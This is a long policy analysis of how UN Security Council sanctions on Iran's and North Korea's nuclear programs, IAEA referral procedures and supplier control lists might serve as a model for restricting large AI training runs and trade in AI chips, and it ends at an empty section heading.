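# UN Sanctions on Iran and North Korea as a Model for Restricting Dangerous AI Programs

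## The Council's sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and the idea of using them for AI

Since 2006 the United Nations Security Council has used sanctions to slow the nuclear and missile programs of North Korea and Iran. The sanctions require every UN member to withhold listed equipment and specialized training from the two programs, and to freeze the assets of named people and companies. They also ban much of North Korea's export trade, including coal and textiles. The Council ended the nuclear sanctions on Iran in January 2016, after the country accepted limits on its nuclear work, but they came back into force in September 2025.

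The UN has no sanctions aimed at artificial intelligence. The idea comes from writers who see the most dangerous AI development as a proliferation problem, which states should work together to contain, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The main guides to what an AI counterpart might look like are these writers' proposals, the export controls that the United States and some other governments already place on AI chips, and the record of the sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

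### How a Council decision binds every state

The Council has 15 members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including those that had no seat when it voted.

The Security Council makes its strongest decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then lets it choose measures short of armed force, which "may include" a complete or partial break in economic relations, in transport and communications, or in diplomatic ties. The words "may include" leave the list open, and the Council has used that flexibility, for example by barring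 North Korea from selling statues abroad since 2016. A target state cannot object that its program is a domestic affair, because Article 2, which keeps the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

Whether a sentence in a Council resolution is binding depends largely on its verb. Mutalov (2025) explains in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* that, by convention, "decides" creates a legal duty, while "urges", "recommends" and "calls upon" ordinarily do not. In 1993 the Council made a nonbinding request when it "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 pact under which all members but five forgo nuclear weapons. In 2006, after North Korea had left the treaty and tested a bomb, resolution 1718 "decided" that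 the country must still submit to nuclear inspections on the treaty's terms.

Each government has to turn the Council's decisions into national law, which its own officials and companies then apply, because the Council has no customs officers or banks of its own. Article 48 of the United Nations Charter allows the Council to place this duty on all members or only some, and it chose all members for the sanctions on both Iran and North Korea.

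A decision of this kind needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto, which is a vote against it by a permanent member. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. No permanent member will therefore come under sanctions itself, and a state that one of them protects is very unlikely to. A single permanent member can also block the lifting of a measure that has no end date, or the renewal of one that expires on a fixed date.

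A sanctions committee, a subsidiary body that the Council sets up for one target, does the day-to-day work. The 1718 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, handles North Korea, and the 1737 Committee handles Iran. According to the United Nations, all 15 Council members sit on the 1718 Committee and it decides by consensus, so any member, elected or permanent, can block a decision there. The 1718 Committee puts people, companies and ships on the sanctions list (designation), rules on requests for exemptions, asks states what they have done to comply, and reports to the Council every 90 days. Some of this work is bookkeeping. For example, in resolution 2397 the Council told the committee's secretary to alert all states once the year's deliveries of refined oil to North Korea reached 75 percent of the limit.

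The Council gave each committee of diplomats a panel of experts, independent specialists whom the Secretary-General appointed to investigate violations and report on them. The panel on North Korea began work in 2009 and the one on Iran in 2010, and each grew to eight members. Neither operates today, because the Iran panel ended with the sanctions in 2016 and a Russian veto ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

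### The two regimes

The Council expanded both sets of sanctions in steps, usually after the target had ignored the previous resolution or carried out another test. The phrases below give the main addition in each resolution, following the United Nations' short descriptions for North Korea and the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

| Target | Resolution | Main step |
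|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1718 (October 2006) | Ban on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| | 1874 (June 2009) | Ship inspections, limits on financial services, panel of experts |
| | 2087 (January 2013) | Listing of those who help evade sanctions |
| | 2094 (March 2013) | Targeted financial sanctions, longer list of forbidden goods |
| | 2270 (March 2016) | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country, first limits on coal and minerals |
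| | 2321 (November 2016) | Yearly cap on coal exports, suspension of scientific cooperation |
| | 2356 (June 2017) | More names on the sanctions list |
| | 2371 (August 2017) | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| | 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports and joint ventures |
| | 2397 (December 2017) | Tighter oil limits, return of North Korean workers from abroad |
| Iran | 1696 (July 2006) | Demand to stop enriching uranium, no sanctions yet |
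| | 1737 (December 2006) | Ban on nuclear and missile goods, first asset freezes |
| | 1747 (March 2007) | Ban on buying arms from Iran, more names |
| | 1803 (March 2008) | First binding travel ban, call for cargo inspections |
| | 1929 (June 2010) | Embargo on heavy weapons, ban on ballistic missile work, panel of experts |
| | 2231 (July 2015) | Endorsement of the nuclear agreement, end of earlier sanctions |
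| | Restoration (September 2025) | Earlier resolutions back in force |

The sanctions on Iran stayed fairly close to the nuclear program, covering enrichment (the process that turns uranium into reactor fuel and, carried further, into bomb material), missiles, arms, and the people and firms behind them. North Korea's began the same way but spread to the whole economy in 2016 and 2017, culminating in resolution 2397, which capped the country's refined petroleum imports at 500,000 barrels a year and ordered governments to send North Korean workers home within two years. Mutalov says the sanctions expanded because nuclear and missile tests had alarmed the entire Council and because the first Trump administration wanted sanctions it could later trade away in negotiations.

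All five permanent members voted for every sanctions resolution in the table, but some elected members did not. The resolutions on Iran of December 2006 and March 2007 passed unanimously, but in June 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929 and Lebanon abstained.

Resolution 2231 endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the agreement that Iran had reached with the five permanent members and Germany. It also contained the "snapback", a procedure for restoring the old sanctions that no veto could stop. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked it on August 28, 2025. The sanctions returned on September 27, and the UN reinstated the 1737 Committee's sanctions list, according to the UN political affairs chief's December briefing to the Council, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback* (DiCarlo, 2025). China, Russia and Iran hold that the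 three governments had no standing to act and that resolution 2231 has expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in Council meetings in September 2026. Two permanent members therefore do not recognize the sanctions regime on Iran, which is a poor basis for enforcing it.

### Chips, computing power and the likeness to nuclear material

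A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The usual measure of training scale is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (short for floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

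Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers link together thousands of specialized chips that each perform many multiplications at once. The best-known is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

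Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training and to keep AI chips away from states outside their agreement, but one such state still acquires 20,000 H100-equivalents from sellers who break the export ban. In real use, chips reach perhaps 40 percent of their top speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to repeat GPT-4's training, and 20,000 would need about a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, which puts the cost of the hardware at roughly $625 million. A government could easily afford that, but it would be hard to smuggle that many chips in a few suitcases.

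AI invites comparison with nuclear material because both kinds of program depend on physical inputs. A bomb program needs uranium or plutonium and rare equipment to process it, while a large AI program needs chips in bulk, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Belfield argues that the chip trade is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and weapons uses) on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. A state cut off from those firms and their customers will struggle to build a substitute.

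Belfield also says that better algorithms, training spread over many distant sites, or an end to the gains that models get from more computing power would undo the argument. Algorithms are already improving, and Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing rises quickly from year to year. The amount of enriched uranium in a bomb does not shrink in that way, so a limit set in FLOP or chips, unlike a limit on uranium, would need regular revision. Chips also have an enormous civilian market, and most buyers have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

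### What the proposals would stop

In these proposals, "dangerous" refers mainly to large-scale training that could produce AI able to escape human control, or AI that would give its users the means to kill large numbers of people, for instance by designing a biological weapon. The term does not cover ordinary use of existing models, nor does it cover autonomous weapons and AI-made propaganda, which diplomats discuss separately.

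Proposals for governing AI have borrowed from nuclear arms control for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified regulation of AI could not import advanced chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors halting the development of superintelligence, is stricter. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict some research, and require monitoring of concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The state in the hypothetical case could pass the training limit in about a day and a half.

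For states that stay out, Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disruption of the program. They would have an Executive Council run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, so the idea of using the Security Council is an inference from the nuclear cases. A treaty would not bind the state with 20,000 chips, which never joined, but a Chapter VII decision would, along with every country through which its chips, money and engineers might pass. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto such a decision. Since the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, the Security Council could act only against third countries.

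The Council's members are some way from imposing such sanctions over AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the Council held briefings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, both without a vote. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, an argument that would put the technology within the Council's remit. The American delegate replied that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which also reports that the US and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that week.

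Even those who asked the Council to act proposed milder measures than sanctions. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that two months later Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to work toward common baselines for the most advanced systems and a multilateral framework for managing their risks, with independent oversight.

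A sanctions regime would need much more. The nuclear sanctions start with a finding that makes a national program a target. They then list forbidden goods, ban teaching and joint research, freeze assets, and provide for the inspection of cargo and ships. The asset freezes can widen into bans on whole branches of trade. Expert panels watch for evasion, and governments report on their own enforcement. Expiry dates, votes or a snapback determine how long the measures last.

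## How a program becomes a target: treaty breach, referral and the Council's finding

The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea grew out of broken commitments. Both countries had joined the NPT and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In both cases the IAEA reported a violation to the Security Council months or years before the Council restricted any trade.

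### From a treaty duty to sanctions

Article II of the NPT contains the promise to forgo nuclear weapons, and Article III adds a duty that outsiders can check more easily. Each state that makes the promise must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure and seal nuclear material. The state declares what material it has and where, and the inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. A government can therefore break its agreement long before it has a bomb, for example, by leaving a laboratory or a few kilograms of uranium out of its declaration.

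Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency, governs what happens next. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance and must report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It decides such cases by simple majority, with no vetoes. The Board has little power to punish the state itself. It can cut off the agency's technical aid and recommend that the General Conference, the assembly of all IAEA members, suspend the state's membership rights. Heavier penalties must come from the Security Council, which has no obligation to act.

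In August 2002 an Iranian exile group disclosed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in 2003 and learned over the following months that Iran had concealed some of its enrichment work for as long as 18 years. The Board delayed a formal finding because France, Germany and the United Kingdom had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and were still negotiating. That arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September but did not say when it would report this to the Council. In February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work at Natanz, the Board voted 27 to 3 to do so, with Russia and China in favor.

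In March 2006 the Council's president, speaking for all 15 members, asked Iran to suspend enrichment. In July the Council made this a binding demand in resolution 1696 and gave Iran a month to comply. Iran refused, and in December, fifteen months after the Board's finding, the Council imposed its first sanctions in resolution 1737. The original complaint concerned old experiments and incomplete declarations, which inspectors needed years to investigate. By December the case had shifted to whether Iran had stopped its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and inspectors could check that in a single visit.

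The two resolutions at most imply that Iran's program was a threat to the peace. They refer to "proliferation risks" and invoke Articles 40 and 41 of the Charter, which belong to the chapter on such threats. Three years after the invasion of Iraq, Russia and China did not want to approve a text that someone might later cite as grounds for war. The Council was more direct about North Korea, determining in resolution 1718 that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security".

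North Korea's path to that resolution was less orderly than Iran's. In 1992 laboratory samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection and, according to Scher and colleagues, was acting on intelligence from governments. North Korea refused and gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal, then suspended the notice with one day to go. A deal with the United States lasted until late 2002, and North Korea then expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had served the rest of its notice ten years earlier. The Board reported the case to the Council in February. The Council discussed it in April but took no action, mainly because China preferred negotiation.

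The Council did not act on the report for more than three years. On October 9, 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device, and five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718. NPT members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, but the Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal announcement and imposed the treaty's terms anyway. The Council was responding to an explosion that seismographs around the world had recorded. A finished AI training run produces no such signal, so an AI case would have to rest on evidence that inspectors and intelligence agencies collect more slowly.

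### Iran's second referral

In September 2026 the Board used the same procedure against Iran again, with a very different result. It had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined the bombing, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the Board with France, Germany and the United States, points out that the Statute obliges the Board to report such a finding. It lists five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board held off reporting to give Iran more time. By the last meeting, inspectors had no access to any Iranian nuclear facility. They could not account for Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, which stood at 440.9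 kilograms before the bombing. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

On September 9 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the meeting that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), a spokesman for Iran's Foreign Ministry argues that the attacks caused what the Board called violations. That is a fair answer for the bombed sites, but it does not explain why inspectors were also shut out of undamaged ones. The Board also made its finding before any bombs fell, when the safeguards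 questions had been open for more than six years.

Iran had a better point about its accusers, because the United States, one of the four governments that brought the case, was at war with it. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), accused the United States of violating the Islamabad memorandum, which came a week after the Board endorsed a diplomatic solution in June. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter.

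The Security Council met on the referral on October 27. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. The referral itself imposed no sanctions, and the two countries do not accept that the earlier ones are back in force. The Board had the same powers as in 2006, but Russia and China, which had supported the first referral, opposed this one.

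### An agreed rule and an isolated violator

This history supports the argument that UN sanctions require an agreed rule and an isolated violator. Countries that apply sanctions lose trade and money, and they accept those losses more readily when they have agreed to the same rule and can see that the target broke it. The NPT provides such a rule, and nearly every state belongs to it. The target must also lack a protector among the Council's five permanent members. In 2006, none of them was willing to protect Iran's enrichment program or North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

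Even a clear breach is unlikely to lead to Council action if a permanent member protects the violator. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had destroyed in 2007. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council did nothing. Some breaches also don't call for punishment. After Libya gave up its secret weapons program, the Board reported its breach to the Council in 2004 for information only and praised its cooperation.

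It is less clear whether a treaty breach is necessary, because the Council has acted without one several times. In resolution 1540 of April 2004, it ordered every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related goods, without accusing any government of a violation. The existing treaties bind states and leave private traders largely to national law, and the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected to the Council acting as a world legislature but voted for the resolution.

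Resolution 1540 is good evidence that the Council can write general rules under Chapter VII. It is a weaker precedent for sanctions, since it names no target and sets no penalty. The permanent members also gave up very little by adopting it, because all five already opposed giving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to private groups, and the resolution left their own arsenals alone.

The bans on ballistic missile work come closer to sanctions without a treaty. No general treaty forbids countries to build missiles, and India, Israel and Pakistan all have them. Yet after North Korea fired seven missiles in one day in July 2006, the Council demanded that it suspend its missile program, and resolution 1718 made that demand binding in October. In 2010 the Council forbade Iran to work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, again making a rule for a single state. The Council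 has never imposed such a ban on a state for its missiles alone. It was already dealing with both states' nuclear programs, and it treated the missiles as a means of delivering nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Council condemned the tests in resolution 1172 and called on both countries to stop their weapons programs and join the treaty. It also encouraged other governments to withhold equipment that could help those programs. But it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. The United States and Japan imposed their own sanctions, which they had largely dropped by the end of 2001. India and Pakistan may have escaped UN sanctions because they had no treaty duty to break, or because neither was isolated, since India was an old partner of Russia and Pakistan of China. The case doesn't show which mattered more.

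This evidence suggests that the Council can act only when the target is isolated. It can act without a treaty breach, but it then lacks the advantages a treaty provides. The NPT gave the Council inspectors with a right of entry and a separate body of governments that established the facts before the Council debated penalties. The treaty also made it harder for the target to dismiss the Council's demand as the will of a few powerful states.

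### AI has no rule to break

No treaty limits how much computing power a state may use to train an AI model, or how many chips it may own. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals mainly with human rights and exempts national security activities. The September 2026 deal on AI incidents between the United States and China is narrow and binds only those two countries. If a third country trained the world's largest model, the model's size would not breach any international commitment.

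The Security Council has never found AI to be a threat to the peace. Its meetings on the subject since July 2023 have produced only speeches and proposals. The obstacle is more political than legal. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In 1992 its president declared on its behalf that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and the Council could extend that reasoning fairly directly to AI that helps people make biological weapons. Loss of human control over an AI system would be a newer ground, and members would probably argue about whether the danger was real.

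Even with a rule and a finding, a permanent member could veto sanctions on its own program. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. The United States and China are both permanent members, so limits on their developers, which do the largest training runs, would have to come from an agreement that both governments accept and can check for themselves.

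An outlier state, one outside the agreement with no permanent member to protect it, is the closest match to Iran or North Korea in 2006. Such states may be rare, because a large AI program needs a lot of money and electricity, and countries that have both tend to have powerful partners. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are wealthy buyers of AI chips and close partners of the United States.

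For private groups, resolution 1540 is the better model. A similar resolution on AI would require every government to forbid unlicensed training above some scale on its territory and prosecute those who tried it. Belfield suggests that a government could deny large stocks of advanced chips to domestic developers that refuse oversight. But resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI resolution used the same definition, it would not cover a company that had its government's permission. The resolution would be easier to pass because it would exempt licensed developers in the United States and China, but it would also exempt most of the computing power.

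### Two proposed baselines

Belfield borrows the NPT's bargain for the Secure Chips Agreement. States that give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards under the NPT keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The chip agreement would similarly give states access to advanced chips if they accept safeguards on AI. A government would first require companies at home to notify it before the largest training runs, report on big data centers and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would certify these rules and monitor compliance, eventually with audits and inspections of data centers. Like the IAEA, it would also be responsible for spreading the technology's benefits.

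This design could punish a violator without a Security Council vote, because suppliers would stop shipping chips to a state that lost its certificate. The loss would have little effect at first, since the chips already in the country would keep working, but it would matter more each year as they aged. The threat depends on exporting countries being willing to turn away a paying customer. It would also be no use against a state that made no commitments, never wanted a certificate and buys smuggled chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

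The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows steps much like the IAEA's. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspected member must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the procedure comes, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, which can call for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which can include the use of force.

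Iran had months at each stage of the nuclear procedure, whereas a suspect under the draft treaty would have days. The draft's weak point is that the Executive Council would act by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block a finding against itself or a friend. Scher and colleagues compare the Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board decides by majority. It reported Iran in September 2026 over China's objection, which would have blocked the report under a consensus rule.

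The draft does improve on the NPT, because its ceiling on training would apply to the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, as well as to other countries. The NPT allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons, and India gives that inequality as its reason for staying out. Other governments might be more willing to enforce a limit that the United States and China had also accepted.

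Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, needs separate treatment because few governments recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest something similar for chips. Security Council sanctions would face the same problem, since the Council's decisions bind UN members and Taiwan is not one. Its cooperation would have to be voluntary or come through American pressure.

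Article XI deals only with disputes between members. The Executive Council could ask a non-member for information, but the non-member would have no duty to reply. The Security Council could create that duty, as it did when it held North Korea to the terms of a treaty the country said it had left. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides a link to the Security Council by requiring its members to bring cases of particular gravity to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

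### The example program

The state discussed earlier stayed outside a US-China agreement and gathered 20,000 H100-equivalents, which were sold in breach of the agreement's export ban. The first step of the nuclear procedure is hard to apply to this program (the "example program" below), because the state never joined the agreement and has broken no duty of its own. The sellers committed the breach, and perhaps so did the governments that failed to stop them. Legally, the state is closer to India in 1998, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, than to Iran in 2006, which had.

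The evidence would be weaker too. No inspector would have a right of entry, so the case would rest on shipping records, satellite images, a large building's power supply and perhaps a defector. Such evidence can show that the chips are there, but it is much weaker evidence of what they are doing, because a data center of this size could just as well be running existing models for ordinary customers. The United States and China could take their findings to the Security Council themselves, since any UN member may bring a dispute to its attention, but they would then be both accuser and fact-finder. The United States presented its own intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Council in February 2003, and much of it turned out to be wrong.

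If the Council accepted the evidence, it could follow the Iranian pattern. It would demand that the state declare its chips, admit inspectors and stop training above the limit, and would impose sanctions if the state refused. The United States and China, having signed the agreement, would not veto this. But Russia, France and the United Kingdom would not be bound by an agreement they had not signed, and Scher and colleagues concede that permanent members would join only if it suited their security and economic interests. If the state bought its weapons from Russia or rented its data centers to a French company, the Council might condemn it without imposing sanctions, as it did in resolution 1172.

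Delay would do more harm than it did with Iran. When the first sanctions began in December 2006, Iran was still testing small groups of centrifuges and was years away from having enough material for a bomb. The example program could repeat GPT-4's training in about a month, which is as long as the Council gave Iran to comply with resolution 1696. In the fifteen months that passed between the IAEA's finding and the first sanctions on Iran, the program could repeat that training about fifteen times, or spend the whole period training one much larger model, and sanctions imposed afterward would not undo the training.

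A faster procedure would require the Council to agree on the rule and the penalty in advance. It tried something like this with North Korea in resolution 2397, which committed it to tighten the limits on oil if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched several in 2022, but when the United States proposed new restrictions that May, China and Russia vetoed them. A penalty would have to take effect without another vote to be of any use against a training run that takes a month.

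## How suppliers' control lists became binding on every state

The Council adopted its first sanctions on North Korea five days after the nuclear test of October 2006. It could move that fast partly because two informal groups of exporting governments had already written lists of the goods a weapons program needs.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of talks among exporters after India's nuclear test in 1974, and the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Neither has a founding treaty. Members promise one another to require a license for every export of an item on a shared control list and to refuse sales that could contribute to a weapons program. Each member then writes the lists into its own law.

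### Inside a control list

The NSG keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges, whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. Its dual-use list covers goods that ordinary industry also buys. The group added the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons program that had relied on such purchases. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts about 65 items in the first version. The IAEA publishes both lists for the group as INFCIRC/254, with a new revision number for each edition.

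Maraging steel, a very strong nickel alloy, is entry 2.C.11 in the dual-use list of March 2006, which appears in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006). The entry covers steel "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength of 2,050 megapascals or more at 20°C. At that strength, a bar with a cross-section of one square centimeter could hold about 21 tonnes before breaking. The words "capable of" extend the entry to steel that has not yet been hardened. Maraging steel gets much of its strength from a few hours in a furnace, so a buyer could otherwise import it soft and harden it at home. The entry exempts pieces that measure 75 millimeters or less in every direction.

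The limit follows from the physics of centrifuges. In a thin spinning tube, the stress in the wall equals the density of the material times the square of the wall's speed. The highest speed a tube can survive is therefore the square root of the ratio of its material's strength to its density. For steel with a strength of 2,050 megapascals and a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic meter, that is roughly 500 meters a second. Ordinary structural steel would tear apart at about half that speed, and a centrifuge's output rises steeply with speed. The entry therefore covers the steel worth using in a rotor and excludes nearly all other steel.

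Some entries cover an item only if it meets several criteria. Frequency changers, for example, turn mains electricity into the high-frequency current that drives a centrifuge motor. The 2006 list covers one only if it supplies at least 40 watts in several phases, works between 600 and 2,000 hertz, keeps distortion of the current below 10 percent, and holds its frequency to within 0.1 percent.

The MTCR's list works much the same way. Its first category mainly covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their major subsystems. The second covers smaller systems, parts, materials and test equipment.

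### From club list to Council decision

On October 13, 2006, France's ambassador sent the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists to the president of the Security Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 13 October 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France*, 2006). The letter became Council document S/2006/814, and the Missile Technology Control Regime's list became S/2006/815 the same day. A day later, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which required every UN member, in paragraph 8(a), to keep everything listed in the two documents from reaching North Korea. The resolution gave legal force to well over a hundred pages of engineering detail by citing the two documents by number.

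The Council also gave its new sanctions committee 14 days to amend the lists, taking into account a third document on chemical and biological goods. The committee released its version of the chemical and biological list on November 1, according to the UN Security Council's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export*.

In December the Council used the same nuclear and missile documents for Iran, but paragraphs 3 and 4 of resolution 1737 were more selective.

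| Goods | North Korea (resolution 1718) | Iran (resolution 1737) |
|---|---|---|
| NSG trigger list | Banned | Banned, except equipment for light-water reactors and low-enriched uranium in finished fuel for them |
| NSG dual-use list | Banned | Banned if the exporting state judged that the goods would help enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work |
| MTCR list | Banned | Banned, except one class of drone |
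| Chemical and biological goods | Banned | Not covered |
| Unlisted goods | Banned if the Council or its committee added them | Banned if the exporting state judged that they would help the nuclear or missile work |

The exemption for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, protected a Russian contract. Russia was building such a reactor at Bushehr, on Iran's coast, and could have vetoed the resolution. No permanent member had a similar project in North Korea. Exporters who used the exemption had to obtain the right to check where the goods ended up, and their governments had to notify the committee within ten days of delivery.

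The condition on dual-use goods left a bigger gap, because two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same shipment of steel. The Council closed most of that gap in March 2008, when resolution 1803 banned everything on the dual-use list except some goods for light-water reactors and IAEA assistance. The resolution also banned the previously exempted drones.

### Old editions in force

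Each resolution refers to a particular edition of a list. If the Council had banned "whatever the NSG lists", a private decision by the group would have changed the legal duties of every UN member. The drawback is that the UN version falls behind, because the NSG's additions and removals do not change what the UN bans until the Council or a committee adopts the new edition.

Resolution 1929, adopted on June 9, 2010, applied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) March 2006 dual-use list to Iran. The NSG published its next edition three weeks later, but the UN committee on Iran did not adopt it until March 4, 2013 (United Nations, *Security Council 1737 Committee Updates the Lists of Items*, 2013). For almost three years, NSG members could apply the new list at home while the UN's binding list for Iran remained the old one.

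National law can add further delay. In September 2012 the Macau government (2012) printed the April 2009 edition of the North Korea missile list in its official gazette. Four months later, the Security Council replaced that edition in resolution 2087.

The lists for North Korea have become more outdated since then. As of November 2025, the committee's page still cited NSG lists from November 2016 and a missile list from April 2014, although both supplier groups have since revised theirs. The committee can update its lists only by consensus.

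Under the snapback clause, the old resolutions on Iran apply as they did before July 2015. On a plain reading, this brings back the editions of the control lists that the committee adopted in 2013. Russia and China, which reject the snapback, are unlikely to help update those lists.

The North Korea committee has also written its own lists. In March 2016 the Council gave it 15 days to identify more goods, and it took 27. The resulting list, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 April 2016 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2016), is stricter than the NSG's 2006 list. It covers maraging steel bars and tubes that are at least 75 millimeters in diameter and have a strength of 1,500 megapascals or more. It drops the distortion and precision tests for frequency changers. It also includes laser welding and plasma cutting equipment with no technical limits. Listing equipment this way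 would be hard in ordinary trade, but exporters lose little when North Korea is the only forbidden customer.

The UN Security Council set a better deadline that November in *S/RES/2321 (2016)*, which gave the committee 15 days to adopt a list of dual-use goods for conventional arms and said the Council would otherwise complete the list itself. The committee finished on the fifteenth day. The resolution also called for an update every 12 months, but none of the lists on the committee's page is newer than 2017.

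### Goods just below the limit

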